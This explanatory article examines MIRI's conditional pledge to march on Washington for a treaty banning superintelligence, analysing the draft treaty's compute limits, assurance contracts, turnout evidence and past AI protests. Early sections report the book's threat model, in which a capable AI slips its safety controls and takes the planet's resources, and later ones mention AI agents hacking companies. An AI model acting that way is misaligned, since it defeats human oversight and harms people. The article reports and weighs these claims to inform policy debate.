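# The "If Anyone Builds It" conditional pledge to march on Washington

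## Who is behind the pledge and what it demands

The "If Anyone Builds It" pledge is an online promise to march in Washington, DC, for an international treaty banning the development of artificial superintelligence. People make the promise on *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organizers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge.

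Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially smarter than any human. The organizers believe that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

### The book and the institute

The book, published on 16 September 2025, is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, and Soares is its president.

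Its argument begins with the way companies make AI. Engineers run an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's outputs look right, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will end up pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the techniques that keep today's models in line to fail once a model is capable enough to ignore them, and they expect such a system to then use the planet's resources for its own ends. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, an article for the news site Semafor (Albergotti, 2025), Soares said most outcomes would be bad for humanity because keeping people alive and well is hardly ever the most efficient way to solve a problem.

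On this account, a careful American company and a reckless foreign one would produce the same result, so a rule that binds only some developers leaves the danger in place. The organizers therefore want a treaty. Albergotti thought the outcome possible but "probably very unlikely", complained that nobody could disprove the argument, and doubted that humanity had a real choice, since it had never stopped innovating in the face of grave risks. The last doubt matters most for a march, which makes sense only if governments are able to stop AI development.

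MIRI came to public campaigning late. In November 2023 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, still described it in his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum as a group that studies the technical problems of making smarter-than-human AI safe (Bourgon, 2023). But in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, he explained that MIRI had already adopted three objectives during 2023 (policy, communications and research) and that the first two would probably take priority over the third. MIRI changed its strategy because it thought researchers were very unlikely to learn in time how to align AI (make its goals match what people intend), and because a government-imposed halt looked less remote after the release of ChatGPT set policymakers talking about extinction.

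Later statements were blunter. MIRI named "broad public communication and policy change" as its top priority in its *April 2024 Newsletter*. A month later, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) was setting up several new teams for this work and had just over two years of funds in reserve. Most commenters on Bourgon's post welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research.

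### Who runs the march page

The march page had collected several hundred pledges by February 2026. Its designer is Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon on the forum LessWrong and works for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, he asked readers to sign up and said he has no other part in decisions about the march. He attributed those decisions to MIRI, writing of "a big MIRI-run March" and of what MIRI "might later decide". MIRI lists the pledge second among the things its supporters can do, after asking their representatives to push for an international pause.

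It is less clear how committed MIRI is to the idea. Raemon called the slogan and design provisional. He had wanted something that a reader persuaded by the book would obviously click on, and he expected someone to rethink the message if the march ever became a serious priority. He had also pitched MIRI a milder demand, "Build an Off Switch", which would ask governments only to lay the groundwork for stopping AI development later. One commenter suspected that the page exists mainly to answer people who ask why MIRI isn't organizing a march on Washington if it believes everyone will die. The commenter also said that MIRI's December 2025 hiring notice seemed to be more about persuasion than mobilization. The commenter was guessing at MIRI's motives, but the guess fits Raemon's description of the page as a low-effort first step.

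### What a treaty would contain

The organizers ask national leaders to declare support for a treaty banning the development of superintelligence and to begin drafting it now. They say several major powers would have to join, but they leave the terms open.

MIRI's own researchers have written a draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China, which would sit on an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. The coalition would first limit the computing power that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, the elementary steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

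| Operations used in training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Unrestricted |

The ceiling is lower than the computation used to train some existing models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

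To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft bans any cluster outside monitored facilities that is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) argued that large data centers are hard to hide because a single H100 draws about as much power as an average home and the biggest sites hold tens of thousands. New chips should be easier to track because, by his estimate, about three factories in the world make the crucial component.

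Inspectors would then need to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Scher described one method, which is to throttle the connections between groups of chips. These groups constantly exchange updates during a large training run but hardly need to communicate when running a finished model, so throttled chips can still serve users but become very inefficient at training large models.

Limits on hardware would not hold for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 operations, but at that rate, a run of that size would match a run of 10^24 today in a little over four years. So the draft also bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research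 is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate from there.

The ban would last until certain conditions were met. One is that alignment researchers have a record of success stretching over years, which the authors expect could take decades. A commenter on Raemon's post pointed out that the march's slogan, "Don't Build It", is in that sense short for "don't build it yet".

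Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan lacks, among other things, the political will to adopt it. They suggest working up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also list its drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the new powers. In his talk, Scher said that verifying the research ban is a weak point and that chips able to report reliably on their own use do not yet exist. The organizers of the march point out that humanity has already backed away from the largest nuclear warheads and some of the worst bioweapons. Scher also uses such precedents, but more cautiously, because governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and because the same abilities that make an AI dangerous make it valuable.

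The draft, written in 2025, is probably also less adequate now. Its drafters judged it technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They explain that controls on training are enough only while nobody has a model that could cause a catastrophe in use or substantially automate AI research. After that, governments must also police how people run existing models, which is far more intrusive. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). If leaders began drafting a treaty now, it might need to include controls on running existing models from the start.

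### Whether one country's ban would help

The organizers also reject the more modest demand that one country ban the advancement of AI within its own borders. They write that such a ban is "not useful", because people elsewhere would carry on until somebody built a superintelligence.

A commenter on LessWrong who was otherwise inclined to join the march found this "too defeatist". The commenter argued that the US government could greatly reduce the danger just by slowing development for a few months to a year, right before AI systems grew too capable for people to control. Raemon half agreed. He would have written "not very useful", and he took the sentence as a way of showing that the organizers were not naive. He thought a US ban would do some good, but only along a rather specific path.

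Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. Six months falls within the range that the commenter called a huge deal, so the disagreement is about how useful six months would be. Someone who expects alignment to take decades, as MIRI does, would see little value in them, but someone who thinks a short burst of safety work on the most capable controllable systems might succeed could see a lot.

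The second view also depends on good timing, and MIRI has the stronger argument on this point. Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, without knowing where the edge is. A country could use up its six-month pause before it matters, or wait too long to start it. Still, a small gain that is hard to time is a gain, so "not useful" is a stronger claim than MIRI's own estimate supports. Soares has also engaged in domestic lawmaking by advising on a US bill about assessing the threat from AI, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*.

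Raemon also expected a ban in one country to be politically harder to sell than a worldwide one, because to most people it would feel like "throwing away the lead for no reason". A bill in Congress has since provided a partial test of that prediction. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and on 23 September they released it. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

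The Act would start with a ban at home and pursue a treaty from there, so it is not quite the isolated national ban that the organizers dismiss. It also covers less capable systems than the march's demand does. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than being substantially smarter than any human. Del Schlangen, a critic writing in Reason, argues that the bill would even outlaw AI already in use, since it also prohibits "precursor" traits that its sponsors attribute to current models.

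The reaction to the bill gives Raemon some support. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged objections from inside and outside the tech industry to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse the ban, though three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Other opponents would object to a treaty as well. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), the think tank's president, Daniel Castro, objected that a ban would deprive Americans of medical advances and higher productivity, and a worldwide ban would do the same. Trump told the United Nations that month that whoever wins superintelligence "wins",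 and repeated his opposition to any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The bill has not become law. When Sanders and Casar released it, the Associated Press gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress (*'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'*, Fortune, 2026). In early December, Sanders was still urging the Senate to pass a pause and a ban (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Newsweek, 2026). Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI), and he thinks even some Republicans might support it. It would be a domestic law, which Raemon expected to be the harder kind of measure to sell.

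## How the pledge works

Visitors to the march page can pledge by entering a name and an email address. They promise to march in Washington if enough other people promise the same. Anyone who isn't ready to pledge can join a notification list instead. The organizers will tell people on the list when pledges reach 100,000 and, if they ask, about other marches near them. A public counter shows the number of pledges and the number of people on the list. On 31 May 2026, the march had about 1% of the pledges it requires.

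The organizers will schedule the march when they reach 100,000 pledges. They chose a large number because they think a small march can send the wrong message. They aim to give at least a month's notice, but if "some pending emergency" pushes the total past 100,000, the march could happen with less notice. They might also hold smaller marches in other cities around the world. If they don't reach 100,000, they will turn to other strategies, which they do not name.

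The pledge has no deadline, and the organizers warn that reaching the required number could take months or years. The attempt can therefore never clearly fail, and somebody who pledged in 2025 could be called to march in 2029. The march has no set date, and pledgers pay no deposit and face no penalty for staying home. The organizers also do not publish any check on identity. One commenter on Raemon's post had entered a name and email address twice and did not know whether the site had counted both.

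### Why the promise is conditional

Suppose the money and trouble of going to Washington amount to 3 units for a supporter, who values marching with 100,000 others at 5 units and marching with a few dozen at 1. Going leaves the supporter 2 units better off than staying home if the large crowd comes, and 2 units worse off if only a few dozen do. If everyone has these preferences, both everyone going and no one going are stable outcomes, because no one would do better by changing their decision alone. The group can therefore stay stuck at home even though every member would prefer that everyone go.

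This kind of coordination problem is called an assurance game. The legal scholar Lee (2012) writes in *Gaining Assurances* that the traditional remedy is to change what people expect of each other. Lee instead examines guarantees that make it less risky to go first. For example, the daily-deal site Groupon promised buyers their money back if too few others bought the same deal.

An assurance contract uses the same device to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. The economist E. R. Brubaker was an early advocate, in 1975. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a dike against a flood. The dike must reach six feet, or the river overflows and the builders have wasted their effort. The payoffs for one townsperson depend on what the mayor announces:

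| Arrangement | Townsperson's choice | Payoff if others don't help | Payoff if others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Help | −100 | 900 |
| None | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people gather | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people gather | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | Stay home | 0 | 0 |

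With no arrangement, a townsperson has two reasons to stay home: helping wastes 100 if the others don't help, and staying home gains an extra 50 if they do. Tabarrok points out that a town of people who would never freeload can still flood, because each of them may doubt that the rest will help. The mayor removes this doubt by announcing that work will start only if enough people gather at the town hall. The temptation to freeload goes away only if the mayor requires everyone to take part.

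The march pledge works like the mayor's first announcement. It protects people who sign from traveling to a tiny protest, but someone who cares only about getting the treaty can still leave the marching to 100,000 others. This is probably less of a problem for a march than for a dike, because many people value taking part in a big protest for its own sake.

A more serious problem is that "nobody pledges" remains a stable outcome. In Tabarrok's town, even the walk to the town hall deters someone who expects the plan to fail, and each absence makes failure more likely. Tabarrok concludes that ordinary assurance contracts may not work in large groups. Raemon estimates that pledging takes only 30 seconds, but a visitor who thinks the pledge can't reach 100,000 has little reason to take even that long.

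Tabarrok's solution, which he calls a dominant assurance contract, is for the organizer to pay everyone who signed if the target is missed. This gives pessimists a reason to sign, since they expect to collect the payment. In the simplest version of his model, everybody signs, the project goes ahead, and the organizer pays nothing.

Such a payment would be hard to add to the march pledge. The pledge has no deadline, so there is no point at which it fails and the money falls due. Because there is no identity check, one person could claim several payments with different email addresses. MIRI would also take on a large financial risk, since at $5 per pledge, falling one pledge short would cost it almost $500,000.

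### How pledges could snowball

Supporters also differ in how large a crowd they need before they will join. One commenter on Raemon's post was willing to fly to Washington for a protest of 100,000 people but probably not for one of 10,000. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does.

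Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Then Granovetter changes one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because nobody has a threshold of 1.

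A conditional pledge can get a crowd across that kind of gap. In the second crowd, one person has a threshold of 0 and two have thresholds of 2. Suppose these three agree to act only if all of them do. Each can then count on two companions, which is enough for all three. Once they start, the person with threshold 3 joins, then the person with threshold 4, and so on until the crowd reaches 100 again, even though no one's threshold has changed.

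However, people also have thresholds for pledging. In February 2026 Raemon particularly wanted to get the count above 1,000, because he thought that was about the lowest number at which a visitor would believe the march might happen, and further pledges might then snowball. Pledging can therefore stall if the count is too low to meet the next person's threshold. For the same reason, a low count is weak evidence about how many people would join a large march. In Granovetter's example, one crowd produced 100 rioters and an almost identical crowd produced only one.

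### From pledges to marchers

Raemon calls the pledge a "conditional kickstarter", after the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Backers there enter their payment details in advance, so the site can charge them if the project reaches its goal by a deadline. If it doesn't, they pay nothing. People who sign the march pledge likewise promise to travel only if 100,000 people sign, but MIRI has no way to enforce those promises.

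The mayor in Tabarrok's story has the same advantage as Kickstarter, because the mayor counts workers who have already come to the town hall, whereas the march counter counts people before they have booked travel. MIRI tells supporters that the condition means "you can be sure your presence will count", but the condition guarantees only that many people have pledged.

How much this matters depends on the show-up rate, the share of people who pledged who then attend. The crowd is the number of pledges multiplied by that rate, and the pledges needed for a given crowd are its size divided by the rate. The three rates below are illustrations, not forecasts:

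| Show-up rate | Marchers from 100,000 pledges | Pledges needed for 100,000 marchers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30,000 | About 333,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 80% | 80,000 | 125,000 |

Before a March 2026 protest at the San Francisco offices of AI companies, for which about 140 people had registered, an events organizer forecast about 120 protesters. The organizer based this on their own events, where they said attendance equals about half of the registrations on the website Luma, or all of the people marked as "going" on another site, Partiful. They warned that turnout at a protest might be different.

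The Luma figure matches the middle row of the table, but it may be too optimistic for the Washington march. People who register for an ordinary event know the date, and most probably live nearby. Most people who pledged to march would have to travel, perhaps years after they signed up.

A march can also attract people who never registered. Volunteers handing out flyers for the San Francisco protest noticed that most people just photographed the flyer, sometimes for privacy reasons. A march with 100,000 pledges would be news, and many residents of Washington and nearby cities might turn up. The crowd could therefore be larger than the table suggests, even if many pledgers stayed home.

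Expectations of low turnout could also become self-fulfilling. Someone who would travel only for a crowd of 100,000 will stay home if they expect just 50,000, because they think half of the other pledgers will drop out and nobody else will come. The coordination problem that the pledge solved at sign-up would then return when people have to buy tickets. MIRI could reduce this risk by asking people to confirm once there is a date, and by publishing the number of confirmations.

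### Promising to come on an unknown date

A commenter on Raemon's post thought it "really rough" to commit to an event on some random future day. Even with 30 days' notice, the commenter could attend on fewer than half of possible dates. If most people were in that position and nobody rearranged their plans, the show-up rate would be below 50%, even without counting people who lost interest or fell ill.

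Raemon agreed that this was a problem but said that people can rearrange their plans. He expected the march to be among the more important things he did that month or year, so he expected to put it ahead of his other plans. He had also thought about adding a button for people who were 80% likely to attend, or who would make a good-faith effort, but decided it would complicate the page too much. In the meantime, he advised people with doubts to join the notification list, which he still considered a useful signal.

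This is a good answer for someone as committed as Raemon, but it doesn't help a nurse with fixed shifts or a parent without childcare. It also makes the counter harder to interpret. Raemon expects that most people who pledge will mean something like "80% likely", apart from rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and others who take their word unusually seriously. If he is right, the total will leave out careful people who are 80% likely to come, because they will follow his advice, but include less careful people who are just as likely to come.

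A separate button would have fixed this with little effort. MIRI could also partly address the objection without changing the page by giving more than a month's notice, which is only the minimum it aims for. With three or four months' notice, many more people could arrange time off and affordable travel.

### The Free State Project

The best-known precedent is the Free State Project, which asked for a much bigger promise. In 2001 Jason Sorens, then a graduate student at Yale, proposed that libertarians move to one small state to change its politics. Participants declared their "solemn intent" to move within five years of the 20,000th signature, and in 2003 they chose New Hampshire. Reason's *Free State Project Participants* (2016) described the pledge as a solution to the "no, you go first" problem, since nobody had to move until enough others had agreed to.

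The Free State Project's organizers had hoped to collect 20,000 signatures by 2006 but were only halfway there in early 2010, according to Reason's *The Free State Project Gets Halfway There*. They then aimed for the end of 2014 and missed that date too. On 3 February 2016, more than 14 years after the first signatures, the project announced that it had reached 20,000. Like the march pledge, the Free State pledge had no deadline, which allowed it to succeed eventually.

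Far fewer people moved than signed. Almost 2,000 had already moved to New Hampshire when the project hit its target, without waiting for the condition to be met. In September 2017, 19 months after the pledge took effect, Sorens still put the number at 2,000 and told InsideSources that he did not expect everyone who had signed to come.

Later counts are higher but less reliable. Kitch (2021), in *When it began, 'I had no idea what it would look like'*, reported that there was no precise tally and that the number of migrants had fallen short of the target. He also gave a figure of 5,223 arrivals for 2016, which contradicts the project's announcement that year. That figure may include sympathizers who already lived in the state, since Sorens said in 2016 that roughly 3,000 of about 5,000 activists were existing residents.

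By March 2026 the organization estimated that between 6,000 and 10,000 people had moved over 25 years, according to the Concord Monitor. That is 30 to 50% of the 20,000. But the project kept recruiting after 2016, so the share of the original signers who moved is probably lower, and the share who moved within the promised five years is probably lower still.

Sorens had faced the same question as Raemon about what a signature means. In 2014, when the project was still more than 4,300 signatures short, he advised people to sign if they thought they had a better than 50% chance of being able to move within seven years. *Jason Sorens lowers the bar*, a post on Miscellany Blue, a blog critical of the project, took this as an admission that the pledge "isn't a promise". Most signers had joined before this advice, so it cannot explain most of the shortfall. But it shows how an organizer who needs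 signatures can be tempted to weaken the commitment that signing involves.

Spending a weekend in Washington is far easier than moving to another state, so marchers should show up at a higher rate than the Free State signers did. But marchers would all have to come on the same day, while the Free State signers could each choose a convenient time within five years.

A poor turnout could also do more harm to the march than to the Free State Project. By 2017, only about 2,000 people had moved for the Free State Project, a tenth of the number planned, but it still had around 20 participants in the state legislature. If only a tenth of 100,000 people came to Washington, a crowd of 10,000 could send the wrong message, which the organizers hoped to avoid by asking for so many pledges.

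## Why 100,000 people, and why Washington

The organizers write on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website that large marches can be very powerful, but that a small march can send the wrong message. They don't say what that message would be, but presumably they fear that if a few dozen people turn up outside Congress, officials will conclude that few people care.

Small AI protests have already attracted this kind of ridicule. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) described the protesters who marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 September 2026 as a "small but vocal contingent" with "apocalyptic predictions". Eastman would probably have disliked a large march too, but could hardly have dismissed it for its size.

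### One big march or a series

In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, Raemon mainly argues that a march of 100,000 people would, by its size alone, show politicians that fear of extinction from AI is not fringe. He distinguishes sharply between getting the existing AI safety community to turn up once and winning "a substantial fraction of mainstream support". He estimates that no city has more than a few thousand people who are likely to come, so a march that large would have to include a great many people from outside that community.

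This argument has lost some of its force since he made it in February 2026. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which the nonprofit Irreplaceable published to promote a walkout in October, collects statements that senior people at AI companies made in a single week of September. It reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Officials who hear this from the companies don't need a march to learn that serious people are worried. But they may not know how many voters would give up a weekend over it, and a crowd could show them.

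Raemon's other reasons are practical. He would happily go to one protest but feels "pre-emptively exhausted" by the idea of several, so he expects people to agree more readily to a single demanding request. Many political causes already compete for attention, and people have "outrage fatigue". He also thinks a long campaign against AI would probably get mixed up with general hostility to technology and unrelated political claims, which politicians would rightly discount. He expects a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, and the larger march would need favors from famous people that he would not want to ask for twice.

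The claim about work is the least convincing. It could be true if most people came because of a few celebrities or one burst of publicity, since those take about the same effort however many people respond. But if organizers have to recruit through local groups and arrange buses, ten times as many marchers will take far more work. Raemon is not very confident that anyone can organize a big protest from nothing. He answers that the pledge limits wasted effort, because organizers can wait to see whether people sign before doing much work.

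One commenter proposed starting with 10,000 people, perhaps in San Francisco. Raemon replied that marches of that size "approximately won't do anything". He later withdrew the remark and accepted that movements more often grow through smaller protests. He still thought that route would be much more expensive.

The commenter's example was Moscow in 2011, where people protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. By the commenter's account, the first big rally drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and the second drew 100,000 to 200,000, because people had seen that it was safe to go. Raemon replied that a first rally of 50,000 is already on a different scale. That is a fair reply to the example as given, but the full history supports the commenter better, since several thousand people had gathered at Chistye Prudy, in central Moscow, five days before the first big rally. The crowd grew that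 quickly because the election had just made people angry, which organizers can't arrange. The rallies also failed to overturn the result, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency again the following March.

Another commenter cited Greta Thunberg, who began her school strike for the climate alone in 2018, at age 15. The commenter argued that if her protest had gone nowhere, hardly anyone would have heard of it, so it could not have sent the wrong message, and that if tiny marches damaged a cause, its opponents would be staging them. The commenter also acknowledged an obvious bias in the example, since Thunberg is famous because her protest grew, and nobody remembers the lone protesters whose protests didn't. The argument also works better for an unknown teenager than for MIRI, because journalists would probably cover a march by the people behind a well-known book and would notice if few people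 came.

The British branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, is a closer comparison, and it grew from a tiny start. Its director, Joseph Miller, said in an interview for *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and one other person came to its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By February 2026 the group could help bring out about 300 people.

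But much of its later growth came from the news. Tens of thousands of people joined its campaign within days in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and warnings from AI researchers about extinction. Miller said everything had changed "suddenly last week". The small protests may still have helped, because without them those people might have had no group to join.

A third option is to set a threshold for each city. One commenter imagined a modest target for each city and a second target for the number of cities that reach theirs. The commenter also suggested keeping the large pledge for Washington and adding local ones. People who can't travel could then take part, and a few early successes might persuade others that the larger march could happen. Adding local marches would mean asking some people to march twice, which Raemon wants to avoid. But MIRI already invites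 visitors to ask about marches near them, so it could try local targets with little extra work.

### Does the size of a protest matter?

A crowd's effect is hard to measure because large crowds form where many people already agree with the cause. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) solved this problem by using rain. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to government spending and taxes, held rallies in more than 500 places across the United States. The paper compared rainy and dry counties that had the same chance of rain that day. Rain keeps people at home but has nothing to do with their politics, so any later political difference between the two groups probably came from differences in turnout.

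Where the weather was good, the movement became stronger, more people voted Republican in the 2010 midterm elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. The economists estimated that each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote. In an early version of their paper, they estimated seven to fourteen.

This supports the organizers' view that more marchers are better, but not a minimum of 100,000. Several hundred thousand people took part in the Tea Party rallies, spread over so many places that the average rally drew only about a thousand. The study also can't show whether small marches do harm, because it compares larger rallies with smaller ones rather than with no rally. Tea Party supporters could also vote for their own candidates in Republican primaries, an advantage that a march for a treaty would lack.

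Most recent movements have had less success. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) examined 14 protest movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the environment. Gethin and Pons tracked surveys, Google searches and Twitter posts before and after each movement began, and compared places that had more protest with places that had less. The protests caused a lot of activity online, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's death measurably changed people's views or votes. The estimated effects of the other movements were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out large ones.

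Raemon hopes to influence politicians more than the public, and the evidence for an effect on politicians is better. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration, altered so that the protesters appeared more or less numerous, united, respectable and committed. Numbers and unity had the most influence on how important the politicians considered the issue, what position they took and what they intended to do about it. This experiment is the most direct support for the organizers' premise, although it measured intentions rather than votes in parliament, and American politicians might react differently.

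Raemon guesses that a march of 100,000 would need to be "a bigger tent" than the page now implies. If MIRI attracts more people by welcoming those who worry about jobs or data centers, the march may lose the unity that also impressed the Belgian politicians.

Size does not guarantee success either. Irreplaceable's organizers cite the rally for a nuclear freeze on 12 June 1982, when about a million people filled Central Park in New York, and write that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". That is roughly true but leaves out how long it took. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not, and the United States never adopted the freeze. In 1987, after a change of leadership in Moscow, the two governments signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. The Central Park crowd was about ten times the size of the one MIRI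 wants, and it did not win its demand, although it may have helped bring about something similar five years later.

### Why Washington

A commenter on Raemon's post asked why the march should be in Washington when most people who care about AI safety live around San Francisco or in London. The commenter thought a march in the San Francisco area would get a few thousand pledges immediately, and that New York might do well because so many people live there. The commenter also thought a European capital might be more practical for an international crowd, because Americans could travel to Europe more easily than Europeans could to the United States.

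Raemon answered that "the whole point is to send a message to DC people". Even in San Francisco he expected no more than a few thousand locals, so about 90,000 people would still have to travel, and asking them to go there would send no message about a treaty. This persuaded one supporter of San Francisco, who decided that more people in total would travel to Washington because it is the more sensible place for the protest. Another commenter still thought that far more people would march in their own city than would cross the country, and that 100,000 marchers would make the news even "in the middle of the desert".

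The best place for the march depends on how many people it needs. Suppose San Francisco could supply 3,000 local marchers. That is 3% of 100,000, which hardly matters, but 30% of 10,000, which could decide whether the march happens. Washington is therefore a sensible choice for the march MIRI has proposed, while San Francisco would be a reasonable place to start if MIRI decided to build up from smaller marches.

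Washington is a better place to march than New York if the first aim is to influence the American government, because the president would have to negotiate for the United States and the Senate would have to approve a treaty. New York also has the advantage of hosting the United Nations. The 1982 rally there coincided with a UN special session on disarmament, and MIRI also wants an agreement among several countries.

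Large numbers of people travel to Washington to protest. Before the Women's March of January 2017, groups applied to park more than 1,200 buses in the city, enough to carry about 60,000 people at 50 passengers each. But that march took place the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration, which gave people a date and an urgent reason to come. Buses are most useful to people within a day's drive, and supporters in California would have to fly.

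The Tea Party study suggests a different objection to Washington. Those rallies took place across the country, so members of Congress could see crowds of their own voters, but for any given member, nearly everyone in a Washington crowd comes from another district. MIRI could reduce this problem by combining the march with visits to representatives, as PauseAI's American branch did on a small scale in April 2026. De Simone reports in *A future worth fighting for* that dozens of people from 18 states met their representatives to argue for a treaty, and close to 100 joined the rally at the Capitol.

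### AI protests that went ahead without a threshold

Other groups have not waited for 100,000 people. Their protests give some idea of how many will come when organizers simply set a date:

| Date | Place and organizer | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Washington, PauseAI DC | The State Department should start negotiating an AI treaty | 7 |
| 28 February 2026 | London, PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives should publicly support a pause | About 300 |
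| 13 April 2026 | Washington, PauseAI US | A treaty to pause AI development | Close to 100 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Every major AI company should agree to pause if the others do | Hundreds |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About 24 |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses, Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development | About 24 at OpenAI's office |
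| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI | A pause and stricter regulation | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Democratic control of AI | Hundreds |

The first Washington march had almost the same demand as MIRI's. Its organizers planned to walk from the Capitol to the State Department and call for a ban on superhuman AI until people could make it safely. PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty* gives a turnout of seven, but this is the event website's count and may miss people who came without registering. Even if it missed half the marchers, MIRI's condition is meant to protect its supporters from a turnout this small. The April rally drew many more people, but it took place alongside a conference that had already brought activists to the city.

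In London, turnout seems to have grown. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers in February and called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI. The clearest result was publicity, including coverage in MIT Technology Review (*One year of PauseAI UK*). Counts differ for the November march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The news agency Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported "hundreds", while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the crowd at nearly 1,000. Speakers asked the government for tighter rules, and Anadolu reported no response.

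Tens of thousands of people had joined PauseAI UK's campaign two months earlier. Even using the higher figure and assuming every marcher came from that group, no more than about one in twenty of these new supporters marched. They had not promised to march, so people who pledge should turn out at a higher rate, but online support can far exceed attendance.

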